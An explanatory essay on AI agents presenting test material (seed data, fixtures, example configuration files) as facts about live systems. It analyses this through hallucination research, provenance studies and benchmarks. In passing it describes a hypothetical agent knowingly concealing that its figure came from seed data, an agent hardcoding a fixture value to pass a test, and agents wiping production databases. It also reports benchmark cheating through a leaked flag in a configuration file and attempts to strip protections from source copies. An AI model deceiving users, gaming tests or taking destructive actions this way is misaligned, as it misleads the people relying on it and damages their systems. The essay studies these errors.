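# When AI Agents Mistake Test Data for Facts about a Real System

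## Test material, real systems and how an agent confuses them

Programmers fill software projects with invented customers, prices, passwords and server replies so that they can build and test a program without touching the live system that real users depend on. An AI agent here means a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a file reader, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a database client, and reads what they return until it has an answer. When an agent works in a software project, it reads the invented data alongside text that describes the live system. It can then act on an invented value or make a wrong-source error, which means presenting a value from test data as a fact about the live system.

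### Why projects contain invented data

An automated test runs a piece of a program on known input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. This only works if the input stays the same between runs, and real data keeps changing. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, gives the usual reasons for replacing a real component during a test: it may be slow or unavailable, it may not return the result the test needs, or running it may have unwanted side effects, such as charging someone's card during a test of a checkout page. Meszaros calls the replacement a test double, after the stunt double in a film.

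Programmers have separate names for different kinds of invented data and for the copies of a system where they use it. The examples below all involve an imaginary online shop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixture | Fixed data or state that programmers prepare so that a test runs the same way each time | A file of three made-up shoppers that every billing test loads first |
| Stub | A stand-in for a real component that returns prepared answers | A false payment service that always replies "approved" |
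| Mock | A stand-in that also checks how the program called it | A false mail server that fails the test unless the program sends exactly one receipt |
| Seed data | Records, usually invented, that developers load into a database to build or demonstrate the software | A script that adds 50 made-up orders to an empty table |
| Example configuration | A settings file with placeholder values that shows developers what to fill in | A line that sets the mail password to "changeme" |
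| Development environment | A copy of the system for programmers to work on | The shop running on a laptop, with no real shoppers |
| Staging | A copy that resembles the live system, for trying out a release | The shop at a private address, one day before an update |
| Production | The live system that serves real users | The shop at its public address, taking real orders |

A project's test material consists of its fixtures, stubs, mocks, seed data, placeholder values and example configuration. In 2023 the database library SQLite had about 156,000 lines of code and some 92 million lines of test code and scripts, 590 times as much. Few projects come near that ratio, but agents are adding more test material. Hora and Robbes found in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to put mocks into the tests they write.

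Good test material resembles the real thing, because the program has to run on it. A test double offers the same interface as the component it replaces, and the software under test, in Meszaros's words, "won't be aware that it isn't talking to the real McCoy". Seed data can also be lifelike, and *Seeding your database*, a guide from the database platform Supabase, suggests using a language model to generate more realistic records. The guide's samples mix true and invented values. One seed file loads the country codes of the United States, Canada and Mexico, which are correct in any system, and another loads a user called John Snow.

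An agent checking a system's configuration is likely to look first in the repository (the shared store of the project's code), where the real values are missing. Laravel's *Configuration*, part of the documentation of a web framework, describes a common arrangement. The team shares a file of placeholder values named `.env.example`. The file with the actual settings, `.env`, should stay out of the repository, because each server may need different values and because an intruder who got into the repository would find the credentials. A search of the repository therefore finds the example but not the actual settings. Even the real `.env` may not show the value in use, since variables on the server override it, and the program falls back on a default in the code where nobody has set a variable.

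### How an agent reads it

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, notes on permissions, a short note on the local environment and the user's request. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the agent runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and all their output goes into the same prompt.

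The environment note in Bolin's example gives the working directory and the name of the shell, but not the database or server the project connects to. When the model reads a file, the path appears in the record of the call. The record of the output has only a type, an identifier that links it to the call, and the text itself. The model can still see where a value came from, but that information is a few lines up, in the record of the call, and isn't attached to the value.

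Signs of where data came from can be quite informative when they survive. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that a file named `test_utils.py` in a `tests` folder implies a different purpose from a file of the same name in `src/core_logic/`. The path often marks data files as test material too, since *About fixtures*, a page in the documentation for the Python testing tool pytest, recommends the tests directory as a place for them. A hostname can also mark a test database. The connection command in Docker's *Pre-seeding database with schema and data at startup for development environment* names the host as `localhost`, meaning the machine on which the command runs. A comment reading "sample data" at the top of a file is an even clearer sign.

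The hostnames, warnings and file names that identify test data are easy to lose. A database client that reads its address from a stored setting returns rows without showing the hostname. A search that prints only line 40 of a file leaves out the warning on line 1. Once a database loads seed records, they no longer carry the name of the seed file and are rows in a table called `customers`, exactly like the rows in production.

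Long tasks remove more of the information about where data came from. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so agents compact the history by replacing the older part with a summary. Anthropic considers clearing old tool calls and results one of the safest and lightest forms of compaction, reasoning that the agent has little further need for the raw result. That is reasonable for most purposes, but clearing the call also removes the path or hostname that showed where the result came from. Some systems also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which may read tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand.

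Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how accurately such summaries reflect their sources. They studied 667 summaries written by OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, during tasks in simulated apps. A judge model searched the tools' outputs and the previous summary for the source of each of the 26,881 entries in these summaries. It found no source for 3.4% of the exact identifiers and 67.7% of the open to-dos. These figures are upper bounds because the judge erred on the strict side. After compaction, the agent could not distinguish supported entries from unsupported ones and treated both as facts.

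Most concrete values that remain after compaction therefore have some source, but that source may be test data. Min and Chen did not test confusion between test and production data, and their check would not catch it. A count from a seeded database would pass because it appears in a tool's output.

Research on provenance, the record of where data came from and how it was produced, has a similar gap. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, finds that studies of attribution link claims to sources but usually take each source as given. It also separates what influences an answer from what supports it, since a tool's output can lead an agent to a decision without justifying it. A fixture value used in an answer about production influences the answer in this way without supporting it. Memory that agents carry between sessions adds to the problem because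 it accumulates content with no traceable origin (*LMLineage*, 2026).

### An illustrative case

In this invented example, a manager at a software subscription company asks the company's agent how many customers are on the enterprise plan and what the API rate limit is (the number of requests per minute the service accepts from one customer's programs). In production, there are 4,310 enterprise customers and the limit is 600. The agent can read the repository and a development database. It has no access to production, and nobody has told it that.

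The agent searches the repository for "enterprise" and finds that the `customers` table has a column named `plan`. It then uses the database client to count the rows where the plan is `enterprise`. The client reads the database address from a setting, connects to the development copy and returns 12. The query and the count are both correct, but the 12 companies come from a seed script that a programmer wrote to fill the screen during demonstrations. The output is a single number and doesn't include the script's name.

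To find the rate limit, the agent searches for `RATE_LIMIT` and gets a single hit, the line `API_RATE_LIMIT=100` in `.env.example`. This time the file's name shows that the value is an example. The real value, 600, exists only as a variable on the production servers, which the search cannot reach. The model uses 100 because it is the only hit and the variable's name matches the question word for word.

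The agent replies that the company has 12 customers on the enterprise plan and that the API rate limit is 100 requests a minute. It gives both figures without a path, a hostname or a caveat. The manager may well notice that the first figure is more than 300 times too small. The second looks like any other rate limit, and the manager may pass it on to a customer. Asking the agent to double-check would not help if it ran the same query again, because the seed data would give the same answer. The agent could have correctly replied that the development database holds 12 enterprise customers, that the example file has a limit of 100, and that neither shows what production has.

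### The definition and its hard cases

An agent makes a wrong-source error when all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent read the value correctly, so the source really does contain it.
2. The value belongs to test material.
3. The agent presents the value as a fact about the real system, or uses it as one.

An agent that makes this error has read the value correctly, so the error differs from misreading a number or making one up, which is what many people mean by hallucination. An agent that reports "the seed script creates 12 enterprise customers" makes no error, because it ties the value to the right source. An agent can also make the error without stating anything, for example by writing a program that sends at most 100 requests a minute because the example file gives that limit. It has then used the placeholder as a fact.

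The definition also covers values that happen to be true of the real system. If production happened to have exactly 12 enterprise customers, the agent's answer would be true, but the agent would still have had no good reason to give it. Counting only false answers would miss wrong-source errors like this one.

A fixture copied from production is harder to classify, because its values were once facts about the real system. Some stand-ins make such copies automatically. *Self Initializing Fake* (2009) describes one that passes the first call to the real service, saves the reply and returns it from then on, without trying to refresh it. Tests rarely need current data, so this is seldom a problem for them. Whether an agent errs in reporting the copied values depends on the date it gives. "There were 3,900 enterprise customers last March" could be correct, but using the same copy to answer a question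 about today is a wrong-source error.

A contract test does specify real behaviour. It checks that a test double returns the same results as the external service it stands in for, and *Contract Test* (2011) recommends running it periodically, often once a day. But it may check only the format of the reply, since a stub often holds a snapshot from a particular date and the exact data does not matter to the test. An agent can fairly conclude from a passing contract test that the service's reply has a field called `limit` that holds a whole number. If it also reports the stub's value of 100 as the service's actual limit, it mistakes test data for a fact about the real system. A passing test is also limited evidence about the real service because teams usually run these tests against the supplier's test instance and only occasionally against production.

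A staging database that the team refreshes from production every night is the hardest case to classify, because its data comes from production but is used for testing. Its records describe real customers, and a count taken from it might be 4,302 when production has 4,310. Strictly, an agent that reports 4,302 as the current figure without mentioning staging makes a wrong-source error, though a harmless one for most purposes. It still seems right to call this an error, because the agent usually can't know whether last night's refresh succeeded, and adding "as of last night's copy" takes only five words. The nightly copy also isn't evidence of production's rate limit if staging has its own configuration.

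A default value written into the code is part of the program that runs in production, so it is not test material. In Laravel, a programmer can write a default next to the name of a setting, and the program returns it if no variable of that name exists. An agent that reports this default commits no wrong-source error, though it may still be wrong if it has not checked whether the server overrides the default. Nothing in production reads `.env.example`, however, so an agent that relies on a placeholder in that file is lucky, in the way described above, if the production value happens to be the same.

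Test material is still often good evidence of how programmers intend a program to behave, but it is poor evidence of the program's current state. For example, a test that checks that the service refuses the first request over the limit is a fairly direct statement of intent, and it is useful to an agent that has to explain what happens to such a request. The test doesn't show how high the limit is in production. Tests can also be unreliable evidence of behaviour. Meszaros warns that a test with doubles runs the software in a different configuration from production, and Hora and Robbes note that mocks can stop matching the real code as it changes.

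The opposite error is to treat a real system or real data as a test, a copy or a simulation. For example, an agent might delete records from a live database that it mistakes for a development copy, and the loss can be permanent.

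## How the error relates to hallucination and grounding

Researchers usually classify a hallucination by comparing what a model wrote with the text it was given. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts that text, as when a model summarizes an article about a company missing its revenue forecast and writes that the company beat it. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that cannot be verified from the text, whether or not it is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this division became standard in work on text generation. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), instead distinguishes faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts.

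The wrong-source error doesn't fit well as either an intrinsic or an extrinsic hallucination. In the enterprise-plan example, the agent told the manager that the company has 12 enterprise customers, when production has 4,310. The answer isn't an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts nothing in the agent's context. The context also contains the number 12, in the output of a query that counts enterprise customers, so most checkers would mark the answer as supported even though it is false of the company.

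A strict checker could correctly object that the output shows only that whichever database the client reached holds 12 such rows, which would make the answer extrinsic. But the checker would have to notice that nothing shows this database is the production one, and ordinary checks test for a missing or conflicting fact. The rate limit of 100 is easier to catch because the path `.env.example` is in the context. A factuality check with access to production would catch both errors, but no public reference work lists a private company's customer count.

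An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this true answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage.

### Three accounts applied to the example

An agent's mistake may be a click or a command instead of a sentence, so *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinated actions as those unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes. Clicking a button that doesn't exist and misreading a file directory are both unfaithful to what the agent observes. Hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions, which can also result from poor planning, missing domain knowledge or the loss of relevant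 history from the agent's context window.

One of their cases closely resembles the wrong-source error. An agent has to message Mike Chen and then Mark Johnson about their passwords. It fails to open Mark's conversation and sends Mark's information to Mike. Like the agent in the enterprise example, it acts as if it had reached a place it had not. However, the screen still shows the conversation with Mike, so the agent disregards an observation.

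By this standard the rate limit is a hallucination, because the agent had the name of the example file in its context and ignored it. The customer count probably isn't one. It came back as a bare number from a client whose address the agent never saw, so the answer is wrong but doesn't misrepresent anything the agent observed. A stricter judge might say the agent invented a state by silently assuming it had reached production. Verdicts on borderline cases like this would be unreliable, since the benchmark's automated judge agreed with human labels on only about 76% of 160 samples.

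The benchmark would exclude the seeded count because the agent never received the evidence it needed. Zhang and colleagues kept only decision points at which the context held enough evidence for the correct choice. The models they tested, all since superseded, hallucinated at 26% to 44% of these points. Those rates measure how often agents disregard evidence they have.

Lin and colleagues start with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under incomplete information. The environment has a true state *s*. The agent receives an observation *o* that shows only part of *s*, and maintains a belief state *b*, its running estimate of *s*. In the example, *s* includes 4,310 enterprise customers in production, *o* is the number 12, and *b* ends up with 12 as the production count.

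Lin and colleagues' general definition of agent hallucination includes erroneous operations driven by overconfidence, so it covers both of the agent's answers. The answers are harder to fit into one of the survey's five types. A perception hallucination is an internal observation that departs from the real environment, but the survey attributes it to faulty sensors or poor encoding, and here the client and the reading both worked. A memorization hallucination occurs when an agent relies on outdated, fabricated or conflated memories without checking them. That type would fit if the agent saved the 12 and used it again a week later.

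The survey leaves the rule for updating beliefs general, but a small calculation shows what a careful update would involve. Suppose that before the query the agent gives even odds that the client connects to production. It also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that production has exactly 12 enterprise customers and a 1 in 20 chance that a seeded database does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the 12 came from production is

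(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

The inputs are invented, but they show that an oddly small count is evidence of seed data. If the client connects to the development copy, the agent should not change its estimate for production based on the count. A bare value of 100 for the rate limit would give no such warning. If production and a test file were equally likely to contain that value, the probability would stay at one half.

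Liu and colleagues make the verdict depend on a choice that the evaluator has to state. The reference world model *W* fixes what is true for the task. The view *V* is the part of *W* that the model can see, and the conflict policy *P* settles which source wins when two disagree. A truth function *T* then marks every claim as true, false or unknown. For an input *x*, an output *y* is a hallucination if and only if

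*T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *y*,

where *T* depends on the chosen *W* and *P*.

If *W* is production, both of the agent's answers are hallucinations. The agent's lack of access to production doesn't change this, because Liu and colleagues count naming the wrong Nobel laureate as a hallucination even when the model answers from memory with no documents to consult. If *W* is the repository and the development database, both answers are true. Benchmark designers can unintentionally decide whether such answers count as hallucinations when they choose the reference world. In the terminal tasks of *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark, the reference world consists of the file system and the running processes, and the questions are about things like whether a file exists or a command succeeded. The statement that `.env.example` sets the limit to 100 is true in that world,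 which contains no production system.

The manager asked about the company, so production is the right reference. Against that reference, a wrong-source error is a hallucination whenever the value is false. If a seeded value happens to match production, *T* returns true, and the answer is not a hallucination even though it came from the wrong source.

Different accounts of the error suggest different remedies. Someone who hears it called a hallucination may tell the model to stick to its context, but this agent already did. In Liu and colleagues' terms, giving the agent access to production would change *V*, and adding a rule that live settings outrank example files would change *P*. Under the MIRAGE-Bench account, fixing the rate limit error calls for a model that attends to file names, and fixing the count error calls for a database client that shows its address.

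### A claim needs a value and a source

The difference can be stated simply. Write a reading as (*v*, *q*, *s*), meaning that the agent found value *v* for quantity *q* in source *s*. Write a claim as (*v*, *q*, *w*), where *w* is the system the claim describes. The claim is grounded only if it passes two checks:

1. **Value:** the context contains a reading of *v* for *q*.
2. **Source:** the source *s* of that reading is evidence about *w*.

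In the example, the agent reads a count of 12 enterprise customers from a development database and claims that production has 12. The claim passes the value check because the number matches, but it fails the source check because the number didn't come from production. A program that searches the context for "12" performs only the value check, so it misses the error.

A source also needs a date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) distinguishes which record a stored memory came from, which never changes, from whether a newer record has replaced it. An old copy of a production count can therefore be accurately linked to its source and still be wrong today.

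Some recent systems attach sources to claims by design. The system in *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) splits documents into small claims and ties each one to an exact quotation, so that every sentence of a summary can be traced to a passage. The model can still misrepresent a passage it links to, so Guan treats provenance and faithfulness as separate properties. With these links, people took less than a third as long to verify each claim. Such a link would take the manager to a line in `.env.example`, where the file's name shows that the value is a placeholder. For the customer count, it would lead to a tool output containing only the number 12, which wouldn't help unless the output also recorded the database's address.

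*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proposes recording which tool supplied a claim and when, as structured data, because a model can fabricate a citation written as ordinary text. That record would still be too coarse here because the agent used the same database client it would have used for production. An entry such as "database client, 10:42" would fit either the right answer or the wrong one.

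### How the origin gets lost

Some searches discard the file path before the model sees the result. The search tool grep prints file names when it searches several files, but has an option to omit them. An agent can also join all the files in a folder into one stream and search that. It then gets matching lines from fixtures and from real configuration with nothing to tell them apart.

Summaries of long sessions can do more damage, because they may replace the agent's findings with someone else's. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which an agent had to fix text that users copied from a terminal with the mouse. The agent worked out that it could intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so. They froze the session just before its first compaction and reran it with Qwen3.8-27B. With the history intact, the agent carried out its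 plan in all 15 runs. After the default summary replaced the history, it did so in 13 of 35 runs.

The summariser did not see the reasoning behind the agent's decision. In 26 of the 35 summaries, it stated flatly that the interception was impossible, the opposite of what the agent had concluded. In most runs the agent referred to the summary or to its earlier work as something reported to it, and in 12 it checked a specific detail. Yet it tended to accept the verdict on interception as settled, and in one run it wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a judgement only the summariser had made. An entry such as "enterprise customers: 12, confirmed" could plausibly mislead an agent in the same way.

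This is the most direct evidence of a coding agent losing track of where information came from, but it is limited to a single session. The confusion was between an agent's finding and a summariser's, and no test data was involved. In the Qwen runs, the summary's verdict had no clear link to the outcome, and several runs reversed that verdict. With a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, every default summary described the investigation as finished, and the agent abandoned its plan in all 20 runs.

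A model can also judge a source correctly but fail to carry that judgement into its answer. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which several web pages repeat a claim about a fictional subject, all relying on one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified the weak origin in 97 of the 100. When it answered from its own written briefing, without the pages, 76 answers presented the claim as established. Adding the model's own label for the source to the briefing cut the number to 3. The scenarios concern repeated claims, not fixtures, but they show that the two checks are separate, since the briefing kept the claim while the judgement about its source did not reach the answer.

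Notes that an agent saves for later sessions go through similar rewriting. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations. In one test, a conversation mentioned that Alice had become an administrator, but her access ended in a later session that the products were not given. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact in all four conversations. An agent using these memories then wrongly granted 69% of access requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. It granted none when the conversation included the correction. The stored note had once been true, like a fixture copied from production, but nothing in it indicated how old it was.

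Naming the source in the note may not be enough. In another of Kwon's tests, five models were mostly just as likely to act on "Alice's clearance is admin" whether the note gave no source, credited a user or cited a system of record. The source label in a note like "12 enterprise customers, from the seed script" may therefore have little effect, although "seed script" is a clearer warning than "a user states". In the same test, hedged wording such as "probably" cut approvals sharply.

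Tight length limits can remove such warnings altogether. In a second study, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon had models compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. A doubt or attribution written in brackets survived 14% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same content in labelled fields survived 30% of the time with Haiku and 56% with Sonnet. In the remaining cases, the model either stored the claim as fact or dropped it.

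*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) finds that a memory which keeps a wrong conclusion but discards its source is worse than an empty one. Without the source, the model can't recompute the value and confidently repeats the stale one, whereas an empty memory would have led it to abstain. Wang and colleagues point out that a later reviewer of a memory without source records can inspect only its surface content. An agent can't trace a note reading only "12 enterprise customers" back to the seed script, but it could find its mistake if the note included the query and the database's address.

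*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this collapse to storing memories as undifferentiated text. Its system keeps raw evidence, search cues and factual claims separate, and requires at least one verbatim passage behind every claim. The system averaged 48.3 on a benchmark of long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the best alternative. The requirement guards well against invention, but it would not stop a wrong-source error, because the seeded count also has a verbatim passage behind it.

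### Invention, deception and test gaming

If the database query fails and the agent reports 12 enterprise customers anyway, it has invented the count. The claim fails the value check because no file or tool output in the record contains that number. An agent that repeats a corrupted tool result makes another kind of error, because it has read a false value from the right source.

**Deliberate deception.** Suppose the agent writes in its working notes that it has reached only the seeded copy and that the manager will probably accept 12. It then tells the manager that the company has 12 enterprise customers. The value and its source are the same as in the honest case, but here the agent knows the source and chooses to conceal it. Under the unified definition, the statement is still false about the production system. However, Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for errors in the agent's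 picture of the world, so the term would not cover this deception.

They also describe an incentive error, which falls between a mix-up and a lie. A model may have some indication that it is uncertain and still answer confidently, because training or prompting has favoured confident answers. For this reason, an agent might register that the database could be a copy but leave out the caveat, without intending to mislead the manager.

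**Test gaming.** Suppose a programmer asks for a function that counts enterprise customers, and the test loads a fixture with 12 of them. The agent writes a function that always returns 12. It copied a fixture value to pass the test, and it need not believe anything about production. Changing the fixture to 15 customers exposes this, because the function still returns 12. An agent that mistook the development database for production would write a function that queries the database, and that function would pass with either fixture.

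### Evidence that would separate an honest mix-up from a convenient one

Investigators first need the exact prompt that the model received just before it answered, since the full session log may contain a path that a summary had already removed. If compaction had removed the hostname, or the client never printed it, the agent could not have read it in the prompt, and a mix-up is the more likely explanation. If "development" appeared in the line above the count, carelessness and convenience are both still possible.

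A single run will rarely settle whether a mix-up was honest, but repeated runs with one change could. Suppose the manager wants confirmation that the company has at least 10 enterprise customers. An experimenter could use Woolford and Suzuki's method to freeze the session before the count, then give the agent a seeded database with 12 such customers in some runs and 8 in others. Honest mix-ups should be about equally common with either number. If the agent accepts 12 at once but responds to 8 by checking the hostname and discovering the development copy, then it checks harder when the answer is inconvenient. This would not prove deception, because training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same pattern.

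The experimenter could also put a clear label, such as "development seed data", beside the count. An agent that had only lost track of the number's origin should then change its answer, as GPT-4o usually did in LaunderBench. If the agent still reports 12 as the company's figure, the error is harder to explain as an innocent mistake. It could still be one, though, because models in Kwon's results often gave little weight to a named source.

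Asking the agent afterwards gives weaker evidence. GPT-4o's 97 correct identifications show that a model can name a poor source on request after failing to use that knowledge in its answer, so a correct reply doesn't prove that it lied earlier. Models can often recall where information came from reasonably well, at least in simple tests. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell words they had generated from words they had been shown. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94% or more, while the smaller Gemma 3 12B fell to 48% in one set-up, about the level of guessing.

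It is also unclear what such a reply draws on. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple factual questions and then report whether each answer came from a supplied document or from their own knowledge. Between the answer and the report, the researchers altered the models' cache, which stores internal state from text already processed. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the report. Transplanting the part for the question and answer from another run changed it every time, even though the words stayed the same. The reports therefore depended on state left over from answering, not on rereading the document. The study did not establish how accurate such reports are in general, and it tested a choice between a document and memory, not between two databases. If the enterprise agent treated the seeded count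 as production data when it answered, its later assurance that the figure came from production may repeat that mistake.

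## Why coding benchmarks rarely measure it

No benchmark appears to report how often agents present test data as fact about a live system. Searches for "mock data", "seeded data", "environment confusion" and "wrong environment" turn up benchmarks for related mistakes, such as choosing the wrong table or deleting the wrong object. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) introduces MockBench, which scores the quality of the mocks that agents write, not whether agents mistake mock data for real data. Some benchmarks detect when research agents fabricate results, which is a different error. The rate of the enterprise-plan mistake is therefore unknown, and could be one task in ten or one in ten thousand.

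### The nearest published numbers

The closest result comes from *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026), in which Zhang, Arık and colleagues tested whether an agent could pick the right tables from a cluttered collection. They took tables from five public databases and made production, staging and test copies, as a company might. The production copy was exact, the staging copy had duplicated rows or blanked values, and the test copy held a random 10% of the rows. Only production copies counted as correct. Their agent, Metadata Reasoner, selected tables for 758 questions and never chose a staging or test copy. A plain search that ranked tables by their descriptions often returned incomplete and test copies.

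Labels made the agent's job much easier, though. Every copy had a name ending in `_prod`, `_stg` or `_test` and a description such as "Sample TEST version", and the agent had instructions to check data quality. The agent in the enterprise example, by contrast, saw only the number 12. The test tables also held real rows, so choosing the wrong table would have produced an incomplete count of real records, not a count of invented ones. The result is good evidence that an agent can use clear labels, but it doesn't show what an agent does without them.

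Other benchmarks measure how often agents act on the wrong object. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, with instructions of varying precision. The agents acted on a wrong object in 13.1% to 31.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Among runs in which the agent acted at all, the rate was 9.6% when the instruction named a unique target and 75.1% when the target was vaguest. These agents were guessing which object the user meant, whereas the agent in the enterprise example was asked a clear question and answered it from the wrong database.

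*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports agents making the opposite mistake, treating production data as staging data. The agents were small open-weight models working on a synthetic shop with separate production and staging data. In one database system, Valkey, every connection opened on the production data, and the agent had to switch to reach staging. In 23 of the 72 trials that asked for a staging clean-up or reset under default permissions, the agent emptied the current database without switching, which wiped production. The layout made this mistake easy, and larger models might avoid it.

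Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER* that resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production, and that few benchmarks test whether models notice the difference. Even the best of the 13 models they tested had a harmful violation rate above 54%. But that rate also includes cases where agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in project files or chose needlessly destructive commands, so it doesn't measure how often agents confuse test data with real data.

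Agents can mistake test data for facts about a real system only if a benchmark contains test data and a separate live system for it to contradict. Most benchmarks have no such system, so a low rate of data-selection errors may not mean that the mistake is rare. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), for example, attributes 90% of agents' failures on its 104 queries to wrong plans or wrong implementations, not to choosing the wrong data.

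### Seeded data is the truth inside a benchmark

Benchmark designers need to start every agent from the same state and know the right answer, and live systems make both difficult. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* avoids live external data partly because its designers could not keep finding and correcting quality problems in it. For agents that change many connected systems, *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) finds that designers are likely to use mocked services or a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm. The designers know the right answer because they write the data themselves.

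Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, set out this procedure in detail for 40 personal-assistant tasks. They define a task as

*B* = (*q*, *E*₀, *G*, *R*, *V*),

where *q* is the prompt, *E*₀ the starting environment, *G* the target final state, *R* the scoring rubric and *V* a program that checks the result. They build and run each task in four steps:

1. An authoring agent invents a scenario and writes the prompt, the ground truth, the checking program and a guide to building the environment. The guide covers the files and any calendar entries, notes, reminders or emails the task needs.
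2. A second agent builds the environment twice from a clean state and compares the two, to confirm that the seeding always gives the same result.
3. The agent under test receives only *q* and *E*₀ and does the task.
4. The checking program compares the final state with *G*.

One task asks for a five-day meal plan based on a fridge inventory, dietary restrictions and the user's calendar. The fridge is fictional, but an agent that replied that the inventory looked like sample data would fail the task despite being right. The prompt template also tells agents to use only the information in the task environment unless the task permits other sources. The seeded environment is the standard for a correct answer here, so an agent is correct to trust it.

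STAGE-Claw does contain a small version of the problem. Its designers add noise that agents have to filter out, including test records, drafts and deprecated items. An agent that treats one of these test records as genuine makes an error very similar to a wrong-source error. But Liang and colleagues group failures to select the right source with other traps, such as mismatched names and time zones. This broad category appears in 69.7% of failed runs, and it is unclear how much of it is due to test records.

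Stub tools can remove even the opportunity for the error. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for models to call tools on 309 tasks. In one, the model writes a short Python script that calls stub functions. For example, when asked for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, it calls a function named `circumference`. The stub returns the arguments it received, without computing anything or contacting an external service. A scoring program compares the call with a reference list.

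The run ends as soon as the script finishes, so the model never receives the stub's reply and cannot repeat it as fact. If one call needs the result of another, the model has to work out the intermediate value itself. This is a sensible way to test whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, but it doesn't test whether the model treats a stub's reply as real data.

Designers of company-data benchmarks sometimes remove conflicts between sources on purpose. *Argo-Bench* (2026) leaves out deprecated tables that overlap with active ones, and figures that disagree between tables, because a messy warehouse would need explanatory notes, and the benchmark would then test how well agents use the notes instead of how well they explore. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) automatically checks that every copied value equals its source. An agent that reads a copy therefore gives the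 same answer as one that reads the original, and a scorer who sees only the answer can't tell which the agent read.

A benchmark can include conflicting sources and still have a clear right answer. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company's history event by event, so that backups, staging tables and old snapshots build up beside the authoritative tables. Such copies are present in up to 68% of the tasks in a generated benchmark. Its simulated music store also has a policy memo about the quality-assurance team's test purchases. A log that agents can't see records which event created or changed each table, and the designers use it to check that every reference answer draws only on authoritative tables. Researchers could use a log like this to distinguish wrong answers based on test material from other wrong answers.

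### A solution left in a configuration file

An agent can read the files that make a benchmark run. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations for cheating and published examples in 2025. One of its benchmarks was Cybench, in which an agent attacks vulnerable software to recover a secret string called a flag. CAISI found that agents had discovered a flag in a task's configuration file. Someone had accidentally included it where the agents could reach it. An agent searching for a flag could treat this file as evidence like any other, even though it was there to run the test.

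CAISI calls this solution contamination, which means that an agent solves a task with information that the designers did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the realistic setting. The score then no longer measures hacking skill. This isn't a wrong-source error, though, because the configuration file was good evidence for the flag, and an agent that submitted that flag would have been correct.

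If the file had instead contained a placeholder flag from an earlier draft of the task, an agent might have submitted it as the real flag. The scorer would have recorded this wrong-source error as an ordinary failure. Auditors have a reason to investigate leaked answers because they produce passes that agents didn't earn, but wrong-source errors are likely to go unnoticed among the other failures.

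CAISI found another behaviour that may be closer to the error. Some hacking tasks give the agent a copy of the target's source code to study. Agents sometimes removed the protections from this copy, presumably hoping to change the program running on the remote server, but this never worked. At least seven models tried it on one benchmark of 15 tasks. An agent that thought it was changing the server had mistaken a copy for the real system. But CAISI infers the motive, and an agent might also edit the copy as a last resort or to test an idea locally.

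### Does training in simulated worlds teach agents to trust them?

Developers also train agents in environments like these, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the basis for both training and evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. If the score always depends on using the seeded data, an agent gains nothing by stopping to ask whether the data is real. This could teach agents to trust whatever their tools return, a hypothesis that no one seems to have tested directly.

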